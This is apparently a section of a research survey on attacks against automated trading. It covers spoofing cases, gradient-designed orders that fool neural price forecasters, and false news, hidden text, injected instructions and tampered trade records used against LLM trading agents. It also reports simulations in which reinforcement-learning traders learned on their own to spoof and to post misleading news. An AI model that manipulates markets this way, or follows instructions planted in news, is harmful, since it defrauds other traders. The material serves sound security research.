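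An attacker can solve this problem by practising on a copy of the target. In He and colleagues' black-box tests, the attacker could use the target agent's environment, so it trained a substitute agent there and practised on it. Haroon and colleagues' attacker also treated the controller as a black box, and it still caused a crash every time when its view of the drone was noisy or showed only positions. But it had trained against that same controller for each condition, so the test does not show whether an attacker with poor sensors could succeed without that practice.

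Sometimes watching the target is enough, as it was for the GPS attacker who waited for the car to drift.

The attacker's need for a model probably protects vehicles less than markets. A car obeys known physics, and its software may be public or the attacker may be able to buy the same car. A plan that works on the copy then has a fair chance of working on the original. An attacker can't copy a market this way, because its prices depend on other traders, who may change their behaviour in response to the attack. Replanning after every trade limits the damage from a bad model, but an attack can go badly wrong when the attacker misjudges the later effects of its own trades, as the greedy attacker's cost of 1,492 shows.

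## Orders placed to mislead trading models

A trader can change the input of a rival's model by placing an order, without knowing who owns the model. Court records show that traders have exploited this for years, although they contain little about the models involved. Researchers have studied such models closely, but only in recorded or simulated markets.

### How spoofing works

Suppose a trader wants to sell 100 shares at 10.01 when the best bid is 9.99. She adds her sell order to the book, then places an order to buy 3,000 shares at 9.98, which she intends to cancel.

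| Side | Price | Shares before the large order | Shares after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.02 | 300 | 300 |
| Sell | 10.01 | 300 (including her 100) | 300 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 500 | 500 |
| Buy | 9.98 | 100 | 3,100 |

The mid-price is still 10.00, but buy orders now make up 86% of the shares in the book, up from 50%. A rival program predicts a price rise when buy orders far outweigh sell orders, so it buys all 300 shares on offer at 10.01. The trader receives $2 more than she would have by selling at the best bid, and cancels her large order. If the program resells its 300 shares at 9.99, it loses $6.

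The program's rule is reasonable because an imbalance between buy and sell orders often predicts the next price movement, as Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*. A program that ignored the imbalance would be safe from this trick but would lose useful information.

The trader also risks buying shares she doesn't want. There are 600 shares ahead of her large order, so it starts to execute if someone suddenly sells more than that. If the whole order executed, it would cost her $29,940.

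### What the law forbids

Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, so whether a cancelled order is illegal under US law depends on the trader's intent. Section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, bans spoofing on futures exchanges, according to *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the CFTC, the US futures regulator. In the stock market, regulators rely on older laws against fraud and manipulation.

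Prosecutors can infer intent from a pattern of orders. In the trial of Michael Coscia, a futures trader, an exchange official testified that Coscia had placed 24,814 large orders in about three months of 2011 and traded on only 0.5% of them. About 52% of his small orders were filled. Other traders generally placed orders of similar size and had a single cancellation rate.

### Spoofing in real markets

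Coscia's case is also the clearest evidence that misleading orders work on computer programs. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia offered five contracts for sale just above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices until the five sold. He then did the reverse, placing sell orders for 184 contracts so that he could buy five back at a slightly lower price. The round took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated this tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

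The programmer who built Coscia's software testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean that it should "get a reaction from the other algorithms". Three trading firms described their losses: $480 in 0.4 seconds at Citadel, $10,000 in an hour at Teza, and probably hundreds of thousands of dollars at XTX. This testimony doesn't show that the firms used neural networks, since a fixed rule like the one in the example above would have the same weakness.

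The largest case involved JPMorgan, which agreed in 2020 to pay more than $920 million. According to the Justice Department's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million*, the bank's precious-metals traders placed orders they intended to cancel in tens of thousands of instances between 2008 and 2016. Its traders in US government debt did the same in thousands more. Fortune (2020) reported that 15 traders had cost others in these markets over $300 million. The case shows that spoofing can happen on a large scale for years, but the victims included market participants of all kinds, so it provides little evidence about particular models.

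A more recent case shows that spoofing can require little money. In June 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) filed a complaint against Mingran Wang, a day trader who had founded a hedge fund. Wang targeted more than 150 thinly traded securities that represent shares in foreign companies, including the Japanese manufacturer Mabuchi Motor.

On January 23, 2023, Wang placed a series of 100-share sell orders for Mabuchi, each worth only about $700. The orders lowered the best ask from $7.38 to $7.04 in less than half a minute. He then bought 4,400 shares through a different broker at about $6.87, the midpoint between the best bid and the lowered best ask. The next day he used small buy orders to raise the best bid and sold the shares for $7.15 or slightly more. He made about $1,270, or 4% of what he had paid.

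Unlike the trader in the numerical example, Wang changed the quoted price. His trades took place at the midpoint, so he could have profited from a program that accepted the midpoint as a fair price, without misleading anyone's forecast.

According to the complaint, Wang gained a total of about $1.3 million from October 2021 to November 2024. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that he pleaded guilty to a scheme involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. He could receive five years in prison (Appel, 2026). He also accepted a civil judgment, and the court will decide the financial penalties, according to the SEC's June 2026 statement.

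### Simulated traders that read the order book

Unlike court cases, simulations can show what would have happened without the false orders. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), Byrd simulated 1,160 days of trading, 200 of them with the spoofing part of the attacker's strategy switched off. The market contained 1,000 traders who relied on their own estimates of the asset's value and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing harmed the fast traders, and larger false orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

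Byrd also used reinforcement learning to train a trader that learned to spoof on its own, according to *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which tests compliance controls for automated traders. Someone who programs a trader to maximize profit might therefore produce a spoofer unintentionally. *TradeGauntlet* also describes work by Wang and Wellman (a different Wang) on how manipulators and detectors adapt to each other, and a proposal to hide part of the order book so that displayed orders influence prices less.

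### Testing neural networks with designed orders

Spoofers like Coscia chose their orders by watching the market. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker could calculate more effective orders. They used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019.

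For every hundredth of a second, the researchers reduced the order book to a single average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighting each price by the number of shares on offer there. Each model took 60 seconds of these averages, or 6,000 values, as input and predicted whether the average would be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later.

For each stock, the researchers trained a linear model, a feedforward network that processed the whole minute of data at once, and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network).

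The attacker could add whole shares at any of the ten best prices on either side of the order book. The researchers built a simple simulation to work out what the model would then receive. An added order stayed in the book and affected every later average until anyone traded at that price. The simulation then treated the order as filled and removed it. Because every step was differentiable, the attacker could compute how each possible order would affect the forecast and gradually build up the most useful ones.

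This first attack was white-box, and the attacker also knew the whole minute of data and the correct answer in advance. The attacker could place up to $100,000 of orders. For comparison, the researchers placed random orders worth more than $2 million. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Stock | Model | Normal accuracy | Random orders | Designed orders | Average value of designed orders |
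|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Feedforward | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Feedforward | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
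| Nvidia | Feedforward | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

For Ford stock, adversarial orders equal to about 0.4% of the shares in the order book cut the feedforward network's accuracy from 36.56% to about 7%, reversing about four-fifths of its correct answers. Random orders worth over 80 times as much had little effect, so the placement of the orders mattered far more than their value.

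The last column shows the amount the attacker would need if every order executed. The average cost was less than $1, because few orders executed and prices were about as likely to move in the attacker's favour as against it. This average excludes transaction fees and does not reflect the risk of a large loss on any one attempt.

### Why Nvidia was harder to attack

Nvidia shares cost about $180 at the time, and Ford shares about $9. An attacker with $24,000 could therefore place orders for about 2,700 Ford shares but only about 130 Nvidia shares. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. The attacker could move Nvidia's average only in coarse steps, and Goldblum and colleagues found that their method worked poorly when it had to round to whole shares.

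The Nvidia result shows a limit of one attack method on one kind of input, not that thinly traded securities are safe. The attacker in this experiment could change the number of shares at existing prices but could not add an order at a new price. Wang did add orders at new prices, and he chose thinly traded securities because a small order could move the quote.

### A pattern that works on new data

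Goldblum and colleagues regarded their first attack as unrealistic because nobody knows the next minute of prices or a rival's model. They therefore also built universal perturbations, which are fixed schedules of orders placed at set distances from the best price to make a model output a chosen prediction. They computed each schedule from older Ford data using one model, then tested it on new Ford data against all three models.

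The table shows how often the schedule produced the chosen answer in test cases where the model would otherwise have correctly given a different one.

| Model attacked | Schedule built with the linear model | Schedule built with the feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Feedforward | 23.75% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The orders amounted to about 1% of the shares in the order book. The LSTM was the easiest model to fool with order schedules built for other models, although it had seemed the hardest to attack. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that its design hid the gradients the first attack needed but did not make it more robust.

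The schedule meant to make a model predict a fall consisted of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Buy orders have lower prices than sell orders, so adding a buy order lowers the average and adding a sell order raises it, the opposite of what a human trader might expect. In the numerical example above, the order to buy 3,000 shares would lower the average from about 10.002 to 9.986. The schedule therefore made the average rise, dip and rise again. Goldblum and colleagues think the models then predicted that it would fall back towards its usual level.

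The test does not fully reproduce a live attack. The researchers started the schedule at the beginning of each 60-second input, so the results don't show how well the schedule would work across overlapping windows. The researchers also reported no comparison with random orders for this version of the attack.

### False prices instead of false orders

Nehemya and colleagues also used a universal perturbation, but they added it directly to the prices a trading program received. Their attacker has to control the data feed, as a dishonest broker or a hacker might. The study shows how sensitive trading models can be, but it isn't evidence that ordinary trading can mislead them.

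The target models read 25 minutes of prices and trading volumes and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. They were right about two-thirds of the time. The attack changed prices by about 0.02%, or roughly four cents on a $141 share, to make the models always predict a rise. Under attack, they predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average. Half of the test cases were rises, so a model that always predicted one would be right only half the time.

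A pattern built for one type of neural network worked almost as well on the others, with success rates of 93% to 95% for IBM and Apple shares. Nehemya and colleagues think this was because all the models prepared their data with the same code. This suggests that traders who use the same open-source software could be at risk, but it doesn't show that the pattern would work against a firm with its own methods.

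The researchers tried several defences. One detector missed the altered data, and another raised too many false alarms. Retraining the models on altered examples reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70% but also cut accuracy on unaltered data from almost 70% to just under 60%.

They also suggested comparing prices from several brokers, which would cost more but could reveal a false feed. This defence would not work against spoofing, because a spoofer's order is actually in the order book and every accurate feed reports it. However, these models read prices from completed trades, so an order that never executes would affect those prices only if it led someone else to trade.

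### Markets that react to the attacker

In the experiments on recorded data, other traders never respond to the attacker's orders. Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, built a small simulated market where they can. It had 40 investors and a market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell, hoping to earn the spread. The market maker raised its prices when the book held more buy orders than sell orders and lowered them when it held fewer.

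The attacker did not know this rule. It trained a simple model to predict the next price movement from the current order book, worked out which small orders would mislead that model, and placed them in the market. Miot ran a million rounds of trading for each version of the market and compared the attacker with a trader who placed similar orders at random.

| Extra trader | Market maker's average profit | Market maker's median profit |
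|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random orders | 71% | 95% |
| Designed orders | 67% | 92% |

The designed orders in Miot's attack reduced the market maker's profit by only three or four percentage points more than random orders did. The other investors lost less than usual, but the attacker lost about 50,000 units of the simulation's currency on average, so nobody would have had a financial reason to carry out the attack.

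Coletta and colleagues found profitable strategies in a different setting, a market simulated by a neural network. The network takes a summary of recent activity and generates the next order. Firms want such simulators because, unlike recorded data, they can respond to a trading program under test.

One strategy kept a large buy order near the best price and a much smaller sell order on the other side. The network had learned that prices usually rise when buy orders outweigh sell orders, so it generated orders that pushed the price up. The strategy bought shares during the rise and sold them at the end for a profit. A similar strategy that pushed the price up by buying immediately, instead of leaving orders in the book, lost money because of the cost of selling its holdings.

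Another strategy exploited a flaw in how the simulator set prices. The network priced each new order relative to the current best price, so a single low sell order lowered the price of every sell order that followed. A program trained by reinforcement learning also learned to push the simulated price, although its only inputs were its own holdings and the spread.

Giving the network more information about the market reduced the first strategy's profit to about zero. Removing the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the best prices from the network's inputs made it harder to exploit but less realistic: simulated prices drifted more than 20% from the day's opening price. A third version measured the imbalance over a randomly chosen number of price levels. The strategy lost money against this version, and prices drifted by only about 10%.

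Coletta and colleagues stress that these strategies were not spoofing, because the orders had a good chance of executing and the trader never cancelled one just to avoid a trade. The profits came from errors in the simulator and might disappear in a real market. A trading program trained in such a simulator could therefore learn to exploit those errors rather than to trade.

### Would these attacks work in real trading?

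The models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked were weak. The best was right 37% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. A model this unsure is probably easy to push from one answer to another. If it assigns a 36% probability to a rise and 33% to a fall, a small change to its input can reverse the forecast, whereas a forecast made with 80% confidence would take a larger change to reverse. A firm could let its program trade only on confident forecasts, and the study doesn't show how many of those the attack changed.

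Goldblum and colleagues reply that profitable price models are typically only a few percentage points better than a simple baseline. If so, real models' predictions may be nearly as uncertain. The models that Nehemya and colleagues attacked were more accurate, but a small change to their inputs still controlled most of their forecasts.

The lack of a realistic market response is a more serious problem. In a real market, other programs might copy a false order, trade against it or withdraw their own orders, any of which would change the input the attacker had planned. Goldblum and colleagues also measured wrong forecasts rather than profits, and their models forecast a weighted average price at which nobody can trade. In Miot's market, where other participants did respond, the attacker lost money.

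An attacker would also know little about a rival's model. Both studies that transferred attacks between models used models with the same inputs, while trading firms keep their inputs and methods secret. Zeng and colleagues note that this secrecy also makes it hard for researchers to reproduce results. Secrecy matters less for simple spoofing, though. Coscia said he had watched the screen and noticed more trading when one side of the order book was larger than the other, and this was enough to make $1.4 million.

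The risk that a false order will be filled limits how large it can be. Coscia's large orders exposed him to as much as $50 million at a time, so his software cancelled them within a fraction of a second or as soon as part of one was filled. A calculated attack could reduce this risk by using smaller orders. The designed orders for Ford were worth about $24,000 on average, although they might have to stay in the order book much longer than Coscia's.

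The legal risk is considerable. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence, and in August 2026 the SEC settled another case, against a Nevada man accused of making about $1.1 million from spoofing over four years. Orders chosen by a neural network would still be illegal if the trader intended to cancel them. But enforcement can be slow. Wang continued for about three years and JPMorgan's traders for more than eight, so the law may not deter someone who expects to go unnoticed.

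There is good evidence that false orders can mislead traders and trading programs in real markets, and that small, well-chosen orders can mislead neural networks in experiments. However, the experiments did not take place in live markets, and none of the court cases identifies a neural network as the victim. Some neural trading models are probably vulnerable to spoofing, since they learn from the same order books, but the size of the effect is unknown.

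### Does the history matter?

Much of this danger does not depend on a model's use of past data. The program in the numerical example needs only the current order book, as do the market maker in Miot's simulation and the model that Miot's attacker used to plan its orders. A classifier that takes a single snapshot of the book as input would be vulnerable in the same way.

A history gives the attacker two extra advantages. First, an order affects the model's input for as long as it stays in the book, so the attacker can change many values while paying for only one order. In the experiment by Goldblum and colleagues, one order left for ten seconds would alter 1,000 of the 6,000 input values. Second, the attacker can create a pattern over time, such as the rise, dip and rise that made the models predict a fall.

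But a history can also help the model if it includes cancellations. A model that receives every order and cancellation could learn that large orders of a certain kind usually disappear before anyone trades with them, as 99.5% of Coscia's did. The averages that Goldblum and colleagues used don't show whether shares left the book through a trade or a cancellation. None of these experiments tested an attack on a model that reads individual orders and cancellations, such as MBOFormer, so it isn't known whether such a model would learn to ignore a spoofer.

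## Automated trading that reacts to itself and to false news

A spoofer hopes that her large order will never execute. An order that does execute also affects rival programs, because it moves the price they read, and their responses move the price again. The second half of the fourth premise is that this feedback can turn a small price change into a large one. A false headline can cause the first change, since some programs trade on news and others then react to their trades.

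### How a trend-following rule amplifies a push

Suppose a share costs $100, and every 100 shares someone buys raise the price by 10 cents. Several firms run the same trend-following program, which buys 100 shares for every dollar the price rose in the last step and sells 100 for every dollar it fell. A trader then buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $101.

If five firms run the program, they respond to the $1 rise by buying 500 shares, which raises the price another 50 cents. If twelve firms run it, they buy 1,200 shares, which raises the price another $1.20.

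| Step | Rise with five programs | Price | Rise with twelve programs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial push | $1.00 | $101.00 | $1.00 | $101.00 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $101.50 | $1.20 | $102.20 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $101.75 | $1.44 | $103.64 |
| 3 | $0.13 | $101.88 | $1.73 | $105.37 |
| 4 | $0.06 | $101.94 | $2.07 | $107.44 |

With five programs, the rises shrink and the price settles at about $102, twice the initial push. With twelve, every rise is larger than the last, and the price climbs until the programs run out of money or other traders start selling. If each change is k times the one before, and k is less than 1, the total movement is:

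total movement = initial push ÷ (1 − k)

Here each program has a k of 0.1, so five programs together have a k of 0.5 and twelve have a k of 1.2. A firm that tested its program alone would see a $1 push grow to only $1.11 and might conclude it was harmless.

This rule needs at least two prices, so a model that received only the current price could not follow it. Feedback can also arise without any history, because programs that read only the current order book change the order book when they trade.

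### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the temporary loss at nearly a trillion dollars.

The SEC and the CFTC published their report that September. By their account, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The investor's program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

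High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The investor's program counted this trading as volume and sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

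E-mini prices fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Meanwhile the disruption had spread to individual shares, a few of which traded for as little as one cent or as much as $100,000.

The investor's program clearly shows the feedback described in the fourth premise. Its input was one minute of trading volume, and part of that volume was other traders' reaction to the program's own earlier orders, so the program went wrong without anyone deceiving it.

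CME Group, which owns the exchange, disputed the program's importance. It said the investor accounted for less than 9% of trading while the program ran, and that more than half of the sales took place while prices were rising again. In a 2017 study of the trading records, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders had not changed their usual pattern as prices fell. Trading programs can therefore pass on a shock while behaving normally.

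### How much did Sarao contribute?

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in London, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing. His software kept large sell orders slightly above the best ask and moved them whenever the market moved, so that they were unlikely to execute. The authorities said these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million on 6 May and made up 20% to 29% of the sell orders in the E-mini book. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a US judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

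His plea did not settle how much the orders had contributed to the crash. They had added to the sell side of the order book for more than two hours, and a program that treats an excess of sell orders as a sign of falling prices would have sold or stopped buying. The CFTC argued that the orders had helped create an imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash.

But Sarao cancelled the orders at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on other days without causing a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reconstructed the day's trading in 2017 and concluded that the investor's large sale, made when traders were already nervous, would have caused the crash even without him. Sarao probably made the market somewhat more fragile, but the crash is weak evidence that a spoofer can bring down a market alone.

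### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or limits trading when prices move too far too quickly. The five-second pause in 2010 was one example. It stopped programs from trading with each other and gave other traders a chance to buy.

US exchanges now use two main kinds of circuit breaker. The first, Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% in each direction for most large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The second stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again for 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. It stopped the market on four days in March 2020.

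A pause helps only if something changes while it lasts. If the twelve programs in the example resumed with the last rise still in their input windows, they would buy again. The pause gives people time to switch the programs off, or to place sell orders if they think the price is too high.

A circuit breaker can also make a fall worse, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it.

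### Speculators who plan a trend

A trader can profit by exploiting trend followers. In the example with five programs, the trader pays an average of $100.50 for her 1,000 shares. Without the programs, she would break even, because selling the shares would push the price from $101 back to $100. But the programs' buying raises the price to $102, so she sells at an average of $101.50 and makes $1,000. The programs, which buy 1,000 shares on the way up and sell them on the way down, lose $1,000.

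Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, studies a more elaborate version of this strategy. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents the research as work by Dou and Itay Goldstein, both at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Their model has three groups:

- A few speculators have better information than the rest of the market and plan ahead.
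- Positive-feedback investors buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, like the trend-following programs.
- Arbitrageurs would normally trade against a price that had moved too far, but they face limits on how much they can do.

The speculators first trade heavily in the same direction, which moves the price away from the share's real value. The positive-feedback investors follow and push it further. The speculators then reverse their trades together and take the profit. They can also create an excessive fall in the same way.

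Two things make it hard for the speculators to cooperate. Once the price has moved a long way, each of them earns more by closing their position before the others do. If two speculators each held 500 of the trader's shares, the first to sell would receive an average of $101.75 per share and the second only $101.25. If no large bubble has formed, it is also difficult to punish a speculator who stops cooperating.

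In simulations, speculators that learned by trial and error overcame both problems without communicating. They settled on rules that used price movements as triggers. When positive-feedback trading was strong, speculators following these rules created and exploited bubbles and made the market much less stable.

Profiting from this kind of manipulation appears to depend on strong feedback. In the market that Coletta and colleagues simulated, a strategy of buying shares outright to push up the price lost money because selling them again cost too much. Dou's speculators can profit because other investors keep pushing the price up and are still buying when the speculators sell.

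These results come from a mathematical model and simulations. They show that programs can learn such a strategy under the right conditions, but they aren't evidence that any trading firm's programs have done so. The flash crash did happen, but the official account of it does not involve speculators coordinating a bubble.

### False news that moved real markets

A trading program receives news as a stream, and the timing of each item matters. A false report can mislead the program only until a correction arrives, but trades made before then usually stand.

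Hoaxes moved markets long before language models existed. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. The hoaxer had bet that the shares would fall.

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, as Wang and Saxena report in a second paper, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). It recovered within minutes once the Associated Press and the White House denied the story.

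On 7 April 2025, a false headline pushed up share prices, which had fallen sharply after President Trump announced new tariffs. Posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had only said in a television interview that the decision was up to the president. CNBC repeated the claim on air, and Reuters reported it. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% that morning, was briefly up more than 3%. The gain vanished after the White House called the report fake. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

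The tariff headline was false but plausible, so neither a person nor a program could have rejected it on its content alone. It would probably also have passed a check for consistency with recent events.

Commentators blamed news-reading programs for the speed of both movements. They probably did play a part, but people were reading the same headlines, and the price record alone cannot distinguish their trades from those of the programs. Programs that read no news may also have joined in, because trend-following programs buy or sell in response to a price movement whatever its cause.

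### Do false headlines change a language model's trades?

A language-model trading agent uses a large language model to decide what to buy or sell, based on prices, news and other information. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026.

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered real headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text that a person would probably not notice. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, report that these changes fooled FinBERT, a small language model that rates the tone of financial text, 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the method. Altering the headlines on a single day reduced the trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. The 67% and 99%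 figures are rates of misread headlines, and a misread headline may not change a trade.

Wang and Saxena tested entirely made-up news in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Their agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US shares. False information changed 62% of its decisions. Messages containing new instructions for the agent changed only 14%, presumably because its job was to act on news, not to follow instructions in it. Without false information, the agent made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs, so chance does not explain the result.

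The 62% is an average over several kinds of false information. Two false reports of serious wrongdoing by executives changed the decision for all 15 shares every time, while vague claims about market mood changed it about half the time. Larger models resisted some attacks better. In a test of five strong attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed 65% of its decisions, GPT-4o 44% and GPT-5 45%. These models are now old, but the three newer ones in the other paper by Wang and Saxena also sold their whole position after one fake headline.

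The effect of false reports also depended on what the agent was already going to do. If it owned a share, it was going to sell, and none of the false reports in one test changed that.

Wang and Saxena added up to 240 ordinary, true headlines to a feed with one false report, and the report still changed the agent's decision every time. In a smoothing filter, by contrast, true readings gradually outweigh a false one. However, the added headlines were general market news and did not contradict the report. The researchers have not yet tested whether genuine news about the same company would correct the agent.

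The agent made each decision in one step from that day's market summary and news, so this vulnerability has little to do with memory. A model that read a single day's headlines could be fooled in the same way.

### What the false news cost

A changed trade does not always lose money. In the same study, Wang and Saxena ran the agent on two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of capital and $10,000 of borrowed money. One false report left the agent very slightly better off on average. Repeated bad news cost it an average of $309. Repeated good news left it an average of $1,309 better off, because most of the stocks happened to rise, but the largest fall in its portfolio's value from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper.

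The agent's orders were more predictable than the resulting profit or loss. Each false report of good news led it to buy about $16,000 of shares, roughly 80% of what it could afford. Someone who knew this in advance could trade ahead of the agent, although the researchers only estimated how much that might earn.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found an equally weak link between changed trades and losses. The system makes small changes to real news, such as reversing a trend or altering a number, and learns from each round which kinds of change affect the agent. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested it on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023 and compared it with three general methods for producing misleading text.

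| Source of misleading news | Decisions changed | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +23.50% |
| LIFE | 15.00% | +39.86% |
| Pliny | 16.67% | +52.73% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 21.67% | +44.18% |
| AutoRedTrader | 26.67% | +22.27% |
| AutoRedTrader, with price history given to the agent | 18.33% | +32.26% |

AutoRedTrader changed the most decisions, 16 out of 60, but reduced the return by only 1.23 percentage points. The three other methods raised the return. One test period on one asset is too little data to separate the effect of the false news from luck.

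AutoRedTrader could also alter the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only post online could not do. Without those changes, the attack still affected 23.33% of decisions.

The last row of the table supports the objection that a history helps the defender. When the agent received a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past, the false news changed five fewer decisions.

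Some agents may pay less attention to ordinary news than these results suggest. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents that could read headlines sold 31.4% of the shares with bad news, while agents without headlines sold 31.2% of the same shares, apparently because falling prices already reflected the news. Giving agents another company's headlines did not change any measure of their risk. The results most likely differ because Wang and Saxena's strongest reports were dramatic and were not reflected in the price data, but the agents also differed in other ways.

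A trading program might learn to produce misleading news itself. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation by Byrd in which one trading program, which learned by trial and error, controlled a language model that posted on a social network. The program learned to mislead another that traded on the mood of the network's posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

### The same numbers in a different frame

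An attacker may not need to state anything false about prices. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested language models that set a product's price in competition with other firms. Like automated traders, these models read a price history that their own decisions help create, though they do not trade securities.

The attacker reformatted the numbers, listed the firms in a different order or added a sentence, such as a claim that demand was weakening, but left the market itself unchanged. The added sentence carried no real information because demand in the simulation was fixed and the agent already knew how it worked.

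Lee and Park measured the effect with a profit index in which 0 is the normal competitive level and 1 is the level firms could reach by acting as a monopoly. The figures are averages across the market's two firms over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

| Model | Normal index | With the sentence about weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 |
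| Gemma-2 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | −1.60 | about −1.95 |

The change for the last model was small enough to be due to chance. Neutral sentences had much less effect, so the content of the added sentence mattered more than its presence. Changing only the format or order sometimes raised profits instead. Lee and Park do not report how many individual pricing decisions changed.

The attack also spread to the other firm, which received no altered information. That firm's price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's because its agent responded to the target's new prices. This is a simple case of the feedback in the fourth premise, and it means that protecting one firm's inputs does not fully protect its decisions.

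### False records of an agent's own trades

An agent also reads records of its own past, including what it has bought and how much cash it has left. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker changes those records. This requires access to the agent's files or software, which makes the attack much harder than posting a false story.

Two types of agent traded on one month of prices for about 100 large US companies, starting with $5,000. The adaptive agent chose its own steps, while the procedural agent always followed the same sequence. The table shows each agent's return for the month without and with the attack.

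| Attack | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| False trades added to stored records | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

In the first attack, the false trades stayed in the files, so one addition could influence many later decisions. This is the persistence described in the second premise, and here it did not fade.

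The second attack put each agent in a loop. The adaptive agent always read that it owned none of a particular share, so it kept buying more. The share's price happened to rise that month, so the agent made money, but it also took on more risk. The procedural agent always read that it still owned a share, so it kept selling. It eventually sold far more than it owned, in effect betting that the price would fall, and lost most of its money when prices rose.

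Yan and colleagues also added false news to the adaptive agent's feed. The agent returned 11.59% with genuine news, 5.26% with false news and 7.81% with no news. They measured returns rather than the share of trades that changed, and they left out transaction costs. The results cover a single month, so they give only a rough idea of the usual loss.

Comparing the stored records with the broker's records would expose both kinds of false holding. Ren and colleagues note that trading firms already do this daily, but found no study that tested it for language-model agents.

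### Many agents reading the same headline

One agent with $10,000 hardly moves a market, but the danger grows if many agents use similar models, read the same news and trade at the same time, as the twelve trend-following programs did.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena measured how three language models responded to news and falling prices, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same choices. With 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions.

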